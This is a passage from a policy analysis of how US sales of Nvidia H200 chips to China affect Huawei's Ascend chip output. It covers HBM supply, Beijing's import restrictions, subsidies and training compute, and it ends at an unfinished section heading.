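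In September 2025, Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies amounted to 700,000 chips. It planned to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies, which would use all 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is more than twice as high. It comes from a later Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship that many Ascends in 2026.

SemiAnalysis's number for 2026 is low because it counts only Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks and foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's total. For Chinese HBM alone, the two estimates are much closer, at 240,000 chips and 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Chinese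 HBM than its chip count implies, because it assumes 96 gigabytes per chip, while a 910C needs 128.

McGuire did not model memory. His median case follows the high end of public forecasts from late 2025 and assumes that the 2026 chips are split equally between 910Cs and 950s. He cites SemiAnalysis as estimating only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis's report gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026.

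### When lost orders would reduce output

Suppose customers want 2.5 million chips like the Ascend 950 in a year and Huawei can make only 1.5 million. An H200 has about twice the computing power of a 950, so assume each H200 replaces orders for two. If China imports 400,000 H200s, orders for Huawei's chips fall by 800,000, to 1.7 million. That is still more than Huawei can make, so its output stays at 1.5 million and the displacement rate is zero.

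Huawei's output starts to fall once imports pass 500,000 H200s, the point at which its order book has shrunk to 1.5 million Ascends. Imports of 3 million H200s could replace 6 million Ascends, far more than the whole order book.

| H200s imported | Ascend orders left | Ascends made | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1.7 million | 1.5 million | 0 |
| 800,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0.38 |
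| 1.25 million | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 million | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The displacement rate falls again in the last row because Huawei has no more output to lose. Three million H200s would displace all 1.5 million Ascends, worth about 750,000 H100-equivalents, and China would still end the year with a net gain of 2.25 million H100-equivalents. Very large sales would hurt Huawei most, but they would also give China the most computing power.

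The order book of 2.5 million is an assumption, since Huawei doesn't publish one. The example also maximizes Huawei's losses by assuming that every buyer can switch freely and that nobody uses an H200 for work they would otherwise have gone without. Still, it shows that the effect on Huawei depends heavily on how many chips Nvidia sells. The 879,000 chips that Washington approved would cut Huawei's output in this example, though actual deliveries fell well short of that number.

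### Signs that buyers want more than Huawei can make

The most direct evidence is that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to a report in The Information cited by Stan. A company short of orders would have little reason to do this. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese trade negotiators also asked Washington in 2025 to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on wafers.

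Prices have also risen. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR rose about 20 percent as demand grew after DeepSeek released a model adapted to Ascend chips in April 2026. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices too. These later increases are weaker evidence of excess demand, because expensive HBM was driving them. At $4,000 each, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40 percent of the card's price. Still, Huawei would find it harder to pass on this cost if its customers had plenty of alternatives.

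In early 2026, servers with eight H200s cost about $330,000 on the black market, 50 percent above Nvidia's list price for China, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Chinese customs officers were holding H200s at the border, and some companies needed the chips urgently enough to consider paying the premium. Part of the premium probably compensated sellers for their legal risk. But it is also evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips specifically, and a company willing to pay it may not want an Ascend.

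All these signs come from a period when few H200s were reaching China. They suggest that Huawei could lose some orders without making fewer chips, but they don't show how many orders it could lose. Some customers now waiting for Ascends would buy H200s instead if they were freely available.

### Whether demand creates supply

Lost orders could still matter later if, as Jensen Huang argues, chip capacity catches up with demand within two or three years. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the example of CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging logic dies with HBM, which was scarce until the industry doubled capacity repeatedly over two years. If China's industry works the same way, Huawei's unfilled orders in 2026 are SMIC and CXMT's reason to build capacity that will produce chips in 2028 or 2029.

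Huang was talking about Nvidia's suppliers. In the same interview, he claimed that Chinese chipmakers already have plenty of logic dies and HBM2, an older generation of memory. Most of the stockpiled Samsung memory was indeed HBM2E, a version of HBM2. But the stockpile is running out, and the 950DT needs HBM3 or better.

CXMT is a good test of Huang's argument because it is the company that would have to end the HBM shortage. Wang and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2025 it was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect this to reach about 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. If Huawei's orders pay for this expansion, H200 sales could slow it by taking orders from Ascend. Those lost orders would matter much less if the money comes from elsewhere.

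Huawei's orders are small compared with the rest of CXMT's business. Epoch AI's estimate includes 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which need about 960,000 stacks. Some of those stacks come from XMC, a smaller memory maker. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, all 960,000 would be worth about $350 million, less than 1 percent of the more than $50 billion in revenue that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to earn in 2026. Even at the black-market price of $4,000 per stack, the share would be less than 8 percent.

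Most of CXMT's money comes from the worldwide memory shortage. In the first quarter of 2026, its shipments grew 11 percent from the previous quarter, while its average price rose about 57 percent. It made a net profit of $4.8 billion on revenue of $7.3 billion, almost entirely from ordinary memory. Sherri Wang's *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (2026) links these profits to CXMT's ability to expand into HBM.

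CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) from its stock listing, less than that one quarter's profit. Of this, 20.5 billion would go to production lines and better memory technology, and 9 billion to research. Its prospectus doesn't mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. The listing could still help HBM production indirectly, since HBM starts as the same kind of die as CXMT's other memory.

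The state funded CXMT before the company was profitable. Investment funds belonging to the city of Hefei supplied 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the project's first phase in 2016 and kept investing through almost a decade of losses. At the end of 2025, after its first profitable year, CXMT still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. State funds will hold well over 30 percent of the company even after the listing.

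So CXMT can afford to expand whether or not Huawei sells more Ascends. But it has less reason to make HBM than ordinary memory, which currently earns higher margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will push CXMT to move wafers to HBM anyway. H200 sales could slow that move if they made Beijing less determined or led CXMT to doubt that Huawei would buy the memory. Such doubt seems unlikely while Huawei is sending its customers to look for HBM.

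Huawei's demand may matter more for yield. While CXMT learns to make HBM reliably, it throws away most of its output, so it needs a customer willing to buy expensive memory. Huawei will buy it because it can't legally buy better memory. If Huawei expected to lose most of its market to the H200, it might buy less from CXMT and so fund less of this learning.

### What demand cannot buy

Export controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much money can improve SMIC's manufacturing. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from exceeding the transistor density of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade, however much Huawei orders. TSMC, which can use EUV, will have about twice SMIC's density throughout that period.

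The controls do less to limit quantity. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and in 2025 the Dutch company ASML could still sell a suitable model, the NXT:1980, even to some SMIC factories. They also found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment.

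Making HBM requires tools that drill tiny vertical channels through each memory die and fill them with copper, so that signals can pass between the layers. Epoch AI lists the filling tools as controlled but the drilling tools as only partly controlled, because the rules cover the American supplier Lam Research and not Tokyo Electron of Japan. Most of the equipment for bonding dies together is uncontrolled. CXMT had also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. The controls still hamper CXMT, which *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) describes as trying to expand while facing restrictions on critical equipment. Wang and colleagues suspect equipment is one reason for CXMT's low yields.

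Huang's estimate of two or three years may therefore be about right for the quantity of Chinese HBM but too optimistic for its quality. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase its HBM wafers about elevenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. But almost two years after the HBM controls began, CXMT was only about to start regular production of HBM3E, and most of its chips still failed.

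In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) argues that taking customers from Chinese chipmakers would work best alongside tighter equipment controls. He recommends starting with a ban on all sales to China of immersion DUV lithography machines, the most capable type of DUV machine. Current rules block sales to only some Chinese companies. The machines are made by ASML, a Dutch company, so the ban would need the agreement of the Dutch government, which he expects to be sceptical.

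The combination makes sense over several years. If Nvidia's sales discourage SMIC from expanding, Beijing can replace the lost revenue with subsidies, but SMIC can't use them to buy machines that nobody is allowed to sell it. In the short run, tighter controls make the orders Huawei loses to Nvidia matter less. If the controls cut Huawei's capacity in the earlier example from 1.5 million chips to 1 million, China could import 750,000 H200s, instead of 500,000, before the imports reduced Huawei's output. Huawei would make fewer chips because of the controls, and Nvidia would mostly sell to customers Huawei could no longer supply.

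## How Beijing reserves demand for domestic chips

A Chinese company can switch from Huawei to Nvidia only if the Chinese government lets it. Since July 2025, Beijing has discouraged, rationed or blocked purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. This creates reserved demand, meaning purchases that go to domestic chips whatever Nvidia offers. Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

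| Measure | Date | Issuer | Who it binds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summons over alleged H20 back doors | 31 July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Nvidia | Published notice |
| Guidance against H20 purchases | July–August 2025 | Unidentified authorities | A range of companies | Unnamed sources |
| Domestic chips only in state-funded data centres | Autumn 2025 | Unidentified regulators | New projects with any state money | Two unnamed sources |
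| Domestic chips on official procurement lists | By spring 2026 | Unclear | Public buyers | A state newspaper |
| Duty to explain why a domestic chip won't do | December 2025, July 2026 | Regulators in Beijing | H200 buyers | Unnamed sources |
| Quota of domestic chips per H200 order | Discussed from January 2026 | No final rule | H200 buyers, if adopted | Unnamed sources |
| Case-by-case import approval | From January 2026 | Customs, then the state planning agency | H200 importers | Unnamed sources, but low deliveries fit |
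| Instruction to keep most H200s in Hong Kong | August 2026 | Unidentified authorities | Companies with US-licensed H200s | Unnamed sources |

### Pressure on buyers in 2025

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, told Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's alleged security risks and submit supporting material, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The notice came about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, and it cited American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

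The summons had little legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law doesn't treat a summons as a penalty, and that a company would likely be fined at most 500,000 yuan. The notice also didn't forbid anyone to buy an H20. But buyers remembered Micron, the American memory maker. The same regulator opened a formal security review of Micron's products in March 2023 and failed them less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove the products, and private companies not covered by the ban also became wary.

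Chinese authorities then sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using H20s, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices did not ban the chips, at least for ordinary commercial use.

The rule for data centres was stricter. Reuters reported in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), published by Free Malaysia Today, that regulators had ordered state-funded projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators said they would decide individually on projects further along. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so a national rule would reserve a large part of the market, but Reuters' two sources didn't know whether the rule was national. Global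 Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force but only "reportedly" ordered.

The procurement lists are the hardest measure to assess. Wang and Delach cite the state newspaper *Economic Daily* for the claim that the lists now include domestic AI chips. Listing makes a chip easier for public bodies to buy, but it doesn't necessarily exclude Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university's procurement results on 21 October 2026 included two Nvidia H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, so at least one university could still buy them.

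### Controls on the H200

Within two days of Trump's announcement on the H200 in December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to limit access to the chip. Buyers would probably have to apply for approval and explain why domestic suppliers couldn't meet their needs, according to Firstpost's *China to keep an eye on what Nvidia sells* (2025).

Reuters reported that in January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter China, and officials warned technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. About two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s. No chips had shipped by May, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

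Officials were also considering a quota that would make H200 buyers purchase a set percentage of domestic chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions*. IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips* reported that Beijing had announced no final policy, but that officials met frequently with companies and asked them how they used foreign chips and why domestic ones couldn't do the same work.

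Beijing eased its restrictions in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reports that applicants also had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. The H200s were for training, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

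By August the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was deciding on orders case by case. Washington had licensed H200s for Chinese companies, but Beijing had also told the companies to keep most of them in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland can use chips there over a network, but Hong Kong has only about 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026).

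Electricity limits make the instruction much more restrictive than it sounds. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 700 watts each, they would draw 420 megawatts, or 72 percent of Hong Kong's data-centre capacity, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

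No text of the H200 rules is public, so their exact wording and how much discretion they give officials remain uncertain. However, American officials and Nvidia have publicly confirmed the rules' effect. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in May that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong.

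### How the rules change the displacement rate

Allowing H200 imports only where domestic chips fall short lowers the share of imports that replace domestic orders. If officials applied this rule perfectly, that share and the displacement rate would both be zero, no matter how many H200s arrived. But officials rely on what buyers tell them, and a company that prefers Nvidia has a reason to claim that Huawei's Ascend chips can't meet its needs. Limiting H200s to training makes it a little harder to exaggerate, although a company could still move the chips to inference later.

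A fixed quota sets a floor under domestic sales instead. In the earlier example, customers wanted 2.5 million Ascends, Huawei could make 1.5 million, and each H200 replaced orders for two. Suppose Beijing now guarantees orders for one million Ascends. Huawei can lose at most 500,000 chips of output, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents:

| H200s imported | Displacement rate, no floor | Displacement rate, floor of 1 million Ascends |
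|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 800,000 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1.25 million | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 million | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The floor matters most when imports are large, because H200s beyond the first 750,000 can't displace any more Huawei orders. A floor of 1.5 million would keep the rate at zero throughout.

The quota that Beijing discussed would have set a ratio of domestic to imported chips, and a low ratio would leave much of Huawei's output unprotected. If buyers had to take one Ascend with every H200, the same customers could meet all their needs with about 833,000 of each. Huawei's output would fall by almost half, and the displacement rate would be 0.4. Keeping Huawei at full output would require three Ascends for every H200, which would also cap imports at 500,000.

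The data-centre rule also helps Huawei by reducing the share of cancelled orders that find no other buyer. The rule doesn't bind ByteDance, but if ByteDance cancels an Ascend order, a state-funded data centre that can't buy Nvidia chips may buy the Ascend chips instead.

The Hong Kong instruction protects Huawei mainly by keeping H200s unused. An H200 running in Hong Kong can do the same work for Alibaba as one in Hangzhou, so it could replace just as many of Huawei's Ascend chips. Leaving H200s in a warehouse prevents this, but it also denies China their computing power.

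Exemptions for the largest AI developers push the rate back up, because those companies are also among Huawei's most valuable potential customers. ByteDance plans to spend 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips in 2026, enough for 160,000 cards at 250,000 yuan each, the price Huawei was quoting for the 950DT in September. The roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by August match about 20,000 of those cards on paper, or an eighth of the order. An allowance of 75,000 H200s, the usual American limit per company, would match 150,000, nearly the whole order. A small exemption would therefore barely reduce Huawei's sales to ByteDance, while a full one could eliminate nearly all of them. Even then, Huawei's output would fall only if smaller companies and state-backed buyers didn't buy the chips that ByteDance no longer wanted.

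### What subsidies can replace

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that China was weighing incentives worth up to $70 billion for its chipmakers, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Wang and Delach describe the sum as support Beijing is already giving, but Bloomberg described a package still under consideration. Either way, the sum is large compared with the revenue Huawei could lose to Nvidia. If Nvidia took half of the $12 billion that Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026, $70 billion could cover an annual loss of that size for more than eleven years. Huawei would have to share the money with other chipmakers, but the state would need to replace only the revenue that pays for research and new factories.

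Grants can therefore keep investment from falling when chipmakers lose orders, but they can't provide users for the chips. A chipmaker can receive a grant for a production line and still have no reason to run it, and Huawei learns little about its chips' faults if nobody uses them.

Subsidising purchases solves more of the problem. In June 2026, Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres, according to The Next Web. If a tenth of that money went to Huawei's Ascend chips, those purchases would be worth almost two and a half times the company's expected AI chip revenue for 2026.

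Import limits also act as a subsidy that Huawei's customers pay. In early 2026, Nvidia's list price for an eight-chip H200 server in China was about $220,000, or roughly 185,000 yuan per chip. Huawei's 950DT costs 250,000 yuan and has about half the processing power, so matching one H200 would cost about 490,000 yuan, or 2.7 times Nvidia's list price. But by the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an H200 server, AsiaOne reports. At that price, each H200 costs more than 750,000 yuan, and the same processing power is about a third cheaper from Huawei.

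Without import limits, the state would have to pay about 156,000 yuan ($23,000) towards each 950DT to offer buyers the same deal. Subsidizing the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would cost around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Beijing could afford the subsidy, which would give Chinese AI companies cheaper computing power. Blocking imports costs the treasury much less but makes those companies pay more or go without.

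### The Chinese debate over speed and independence

Chinese commentators disagree about whether reserving demand for domestic chips is worth the loss of computing power. In Wang and Delach's survey, supporters of buying the H200 argue that China has the engineers and applications but not enough computing power, and that the shortage slows training and limits how many users companies can serve. State media concede much of this. In July 2025, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chip then available to China could not meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models.

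Opponents reply that Washington could cut off the supply again. The H20 ban of April 2025 came without warning and stranded companies that had built their systems around the chip. *Economic Daily* argued in December that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust lost through erratic American policy. On this view, buying H200s is risky even if they are better and cheaper, because a company that plans around them may have to rebuild its systems later. Opponents also cite the alleged back doors and the cost of moving away from Nvidia's software.

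The undercutting argument assumes that Nvidia imports would crowd out China's domestic chips, and Chinese opponents of the imports fear the same thing. American supporters of the sales conclude that Washington should sell the chips, while the Chinese opponents conclude that Beijing should refuse them. If Beijing does refuse them, the American policy can fail even if the assumption is true.

American officials may have made China more likely to refuse the H20 by explaining their strategy in public. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth. But the commentary in the survey doesn't show how Chinese officials reached their decisions. State newspapers may have been justifying a policy that Beijing had chosen for other reasons, such as security.

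### Why Beijing turned chips away

On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump approved H200 sales, David Sacks said China was refusing the chips "because they want to prop up and subsidize Huawei". He said the administration's calculation had included taking market share from Huawei, but "I think the Chinese government has figured that out". This was a concession, since he had defended the H20 sales on the same grounds, though he still supported the decision to sell. His remarks aren't independent evidence of Beijing's motives, because he was relying on the Financial Times report about the planned approval process.

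McGuire, writing at about the same time, thought the refusal of H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He reasoned that China is so short of computing power that any American chips would help, so Beijing was either holding out for better ones or, far less likely in his view, didn't understand how little its own factories could make. The timing partly supports him, since China shunned the H20 in August and by December Washington was offering the far more powerful H200.

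Beijing then got the better offer and blocked that too, which is hard to explain as purely a bargaining tactic. It might have been holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, since officials asked Chinese companies how interested they would be in those chips. But a government bargaining only for computing power would have had little reason to leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong almost a year later. McGuire's two options also leave out a third, that Beijing knew what it was giving up and cared more about building its own industry.

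MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, takes something like this third view. Its paper *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes a policy of letting a few leading model developers buy H200s while steering smaller companies to domestic chips. MERICS analyst Wendy Chang expects Beijing to keep balancing the two goals as long as Washington allows the exports. Even Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has said that imported chips could relieve pressure on AI research.

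MERICS's reading fits 2026 best. Beijing approved some chips when demand soared in July, reserved them for training and kept most of the rest off the mainland. Analysts quoted by Feng similarly called the July approvals a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage for training while domestic chipmakers caught up. This reading's weakness is that almost any level of imports could count as a balance. Predicting the displacement rate would require knowing how much computing power Beijing will give up to protect a given amount of domestic production.

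### Whether the protection would survive a better offer

The 600,000 H200s in stock in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of Huawei's entire expected 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing has kept most of them out even though its AI companies want them, so it is evidently willing to forgo a lot of computing power. Offering more H200s wouldn't directly weaken the customs controls, because Beijing can refuse the second million as easily as the first, but China would forgo more computing power with each refusal.

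The companies would buy more if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful workstation card that American rules allow, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The orders are worth more than $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. They probably overstate demand, since buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. One source said Nvidia might deliver only 5 to 10 percent, but even 5 percent would be more than 150,000 cards. If Beijing let these cards in freely while restricting the H200, buyers could use them for some of the inference work that Beijing wants to keep for Chinese chips.

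Beijing would find better chips harder to refuse, because refusing them would put Chinese AI companies further behind their American competitors. It would probably let leading developers buy some, as it did with the H200, and keep other buyers on domestic chips. Some chips already get past the controls. AsiaOne's sources said small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries, and one said sellers were offering servers with banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan.

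If Beijing loosened its rules, the effect on Huawei would depend as much on the size of Huawei's backlog as on the quality of the offer. Beijing eased the rules in July 2026 during a severe shortage, when Huawei could probably sell every Ascend it made and so lost little from the exemption. If Washington offered large numbers of Blackwells in 2028, after SMIC and CXMT had expanded, the same exemptions could leave Huawei with chips it couldn't sell. But Beijing would then have less reason to grant them, because it would need imports less and have more domestic production to protect.

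## What imported Nvidia chips supply while domestic output grows

Chinese officials eased their limits on the H200 in the summer of 2026 so that the country's largest AI developers could keep building advanced models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The interim-compute argument is that Huawei won't be able to supply enough good training chips for some years, and that Nvidia's chips let Chinese developers keep training in the meantime instead of falling further behind their American rivals. If Beijing protects Huawei's orders, the argument goes, the sales help China through the years when its own chip supply is weakest without slowing Huawei's growth, and Huawei then takes over as the supplier.

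### Why training needs Nvidia's chips most

To train a large model, a developer splits the work among thousands of chips. They process different pieces of it, exchange results and then take the next step together, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. The length of a run also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's nominal speed that it achieves in practice:

training time = total computing work ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

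Suppose 10,000 H200s finish a run in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. An Ascend 950 has about half the rated processing power of an H200, so 10,000 of them would take 178 days at the same utilisation. If Huawei's less mature software limited utilisation to 30 percent, they would take 237 days.

The developer could finish in 90 days by using about 26,000 Ascends instead. The 950DT, which has high-bandwidth memory, is probably the better version for training, and 26,000 would be 8 percent of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026. A large company could probably get that many, but keeping them working together is harder. A bigger cluster spends more time passing data between chips and breaks down more often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a fault would interrupt a 10,000-chip cluster about every four and a half hours and a 26,000-chip cluster about every hour and 40 minutes.

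Inference tolerates slower and less reliable chips better than training does. Each copy of a finished model runs on a small group of chips, independently of the others, so a company can add slower chips alongside faster ones, and a fault stops only one copy. Beijing prefers H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. That preference directs the imports to the work where Huawei's Ascend chips are the poorest substitute, which is also where the imports take the least business from Huawei.

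A company that spends a few months training a model on H200s can then adapt it to run on Ascends and serve customers with it for as long as the model stays competitive.

Even so, American developers were buying much newer chips than the H200, and in far larger numbers. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 came to $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres worldwide. At that volume, the H200 could only slow the rate at which Chinese developers fell behind in computing power.

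### From 2 million orders to 10,000 chips per company

| Stage | Date | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese buyers | January 2026 | about 2 million |
| Beijing's conditional clearance for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | January 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| US licences for about ten firms at 75,000 each | May 2026 | up to 750,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve for training | July 2026 | possibly under 200,000 |
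| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | August 2026 | about 20,000 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | November 2026 | about 600,000 |

The 2 million orders, which The Next Web describes as reported rather than confirmed, probably overstate firm demand. That January, Nvidia required Chinese buyers to pay in full upfront. At Nvidia's list price in China, which works out to about $27,500 per chip, 2 million H200s would have cost $55 billion. Buyers are unlikely to have paid that much for chips that customs officers were turning away.

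Jensen Huang told investors in March that Nvidia had received purchase orders from China and restarted H200 production, according to The Next Web. Demand then weakened, and in its report for the quarter ending 26 July, Nvidia (2026) disclosed a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and supply commitments that it no longer needed. It said Chinese government restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licences for.

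Reports differ on how many chips each American licence covered. In March, Bloomberg reported a limit of 75,000 per company, and coverage of the May approvals repeated that number, but in August the Financial Times reported 100,000. The Next Web found no record of a change to the limit. The limit also varied by company, as Tencent's larger approval shows. The discrepancy had little practical effect in 2026, because Beijing let in so few chips that no company came near its American limit.

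ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia chips by 19 August. Lenovo and other server makers had just told Chinese customers they could order H200 servers again. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, according to AsiaOne. The 20,000 chips that had arrived by August provide only about 2 percent as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output.

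### How many H200s Nvidia's revenue can account for

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on these reports. The company had earned nothing from the H200 in China by May. In the quarter ending 26 July, Hopper chips shipped to China brought in less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. With the $2.4 billion from the following quarter, the total is at most $3.3 billion.

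number of H200s = Nvidia's licensed revenue ÷ its revenue per chip

At $27,500 per chip, $3.3 billion pays for about 120,000 H200s. That price is based on the list price of an eight-chip server, which includes other parts, so Nvidia may earn less per chip. At $20,000 per chip, the total would be about 165,000. Both totals are far below the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were in Hong Kong. To have sold 600,000, Nvidia would have had to charge about $5,500 each, a fifth of $27,500, while also paying the 25 percent tariff. Nvidia told investors that it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers.

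Timing doesn't explain the gap. On 14 July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler still called the volume shipped trivial (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026), so almost all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive in the next four months. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter covers most of that period, and its forecast for the following quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China, according to AsiaOne.

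The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources, who may have included chips that Nvidia still owned, counted orders as stock, or simply been wrong. If Chinese companies had only about 100,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing was holding back the equivalent of about a ninth of Huawei's expected 2026 output, rather than two thirds. That would still be a real sacrifice, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would keep refusing chips in large numbers.

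The chips in Hong Kong are also of little use there. ByteDance and Tencent have no data centres in the territory, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Chinese developers therefore gained less computing power from the H200 in 2026 than one would infer even from Nvidia's revenue.

### When an H200 replaces another Nvidia chip

A company that can't import an H200 doesn't have to choose between buying an Ascend and going without. It can rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre and use them over a network, or buy smuggled ones. What an import adds depends on which of these the company would have done. The table shows the effect of 100,000 H200s, in H100-equivalents:

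| What the H200s replace | Huawei's output | Computing power inside China | Computing power available to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as buyers would have gone without | No change | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Ascends that then find no other buyer | −100,000 | No change | No change |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | No change | +100,000 | No change |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | No change | No change | No change |

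Real imports would be a mixture:

net gain for Chinese firms = imports × (1 − displacement rate − share replacing rented or smuggled chips)

Chinese firms would gain 50,000 H100-equivalents from 100,000 H200s if the displacement rate were 0.2 and 30 percent of the H200s replaced rented or smuggled chips. Ignoring this replacement of rented and smuggled chips would put the gain at 80,000.

This weakens both sides' arguments. Nvidia can't take an order from Huawei if the customer was going to use Nvidia's chips anyway, and critics of the sales exaggerate when they count every H200 as extra computing power for China. Owning a chip still differs from renting one, because Washington can cut off access to a foreign data centre much more easily than it can recover a chip from Hangzhou.

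Chinese firms were so short of computing power in 2026 that most would probably have used H200s in addition to their rented chips, so the share of H200s replacing rented chips may have been small, although nobody has published a reliable estimate. Smuggling was probably not much of a substitute either. AsiaOne's sources said small quantities of chips were arriving through intermediaries, and sellers' asking price for an H200 server roughly tripled in a year. Prices would probably have risen less if smugglers could easily have brought in more. Nvidia also made diversion harder in July by removing more than half of its Asian customers from its internal list of approved buyers, according to The Next Web.

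The asking prices also suggest that some buyers don't see Ascends as a close substitute. In October sellers asked about the price of three Ascend 950DTs for one H200, although the three together have about 50 percent more processing power on paper. Anyone who paid that price either couldn't get enough Ascends or thought an H200 was worth at least three of them. In both cases Huawei lost little business to the purchase. However, the prices come from one anonymous source and don't show how many servers people bought.

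### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

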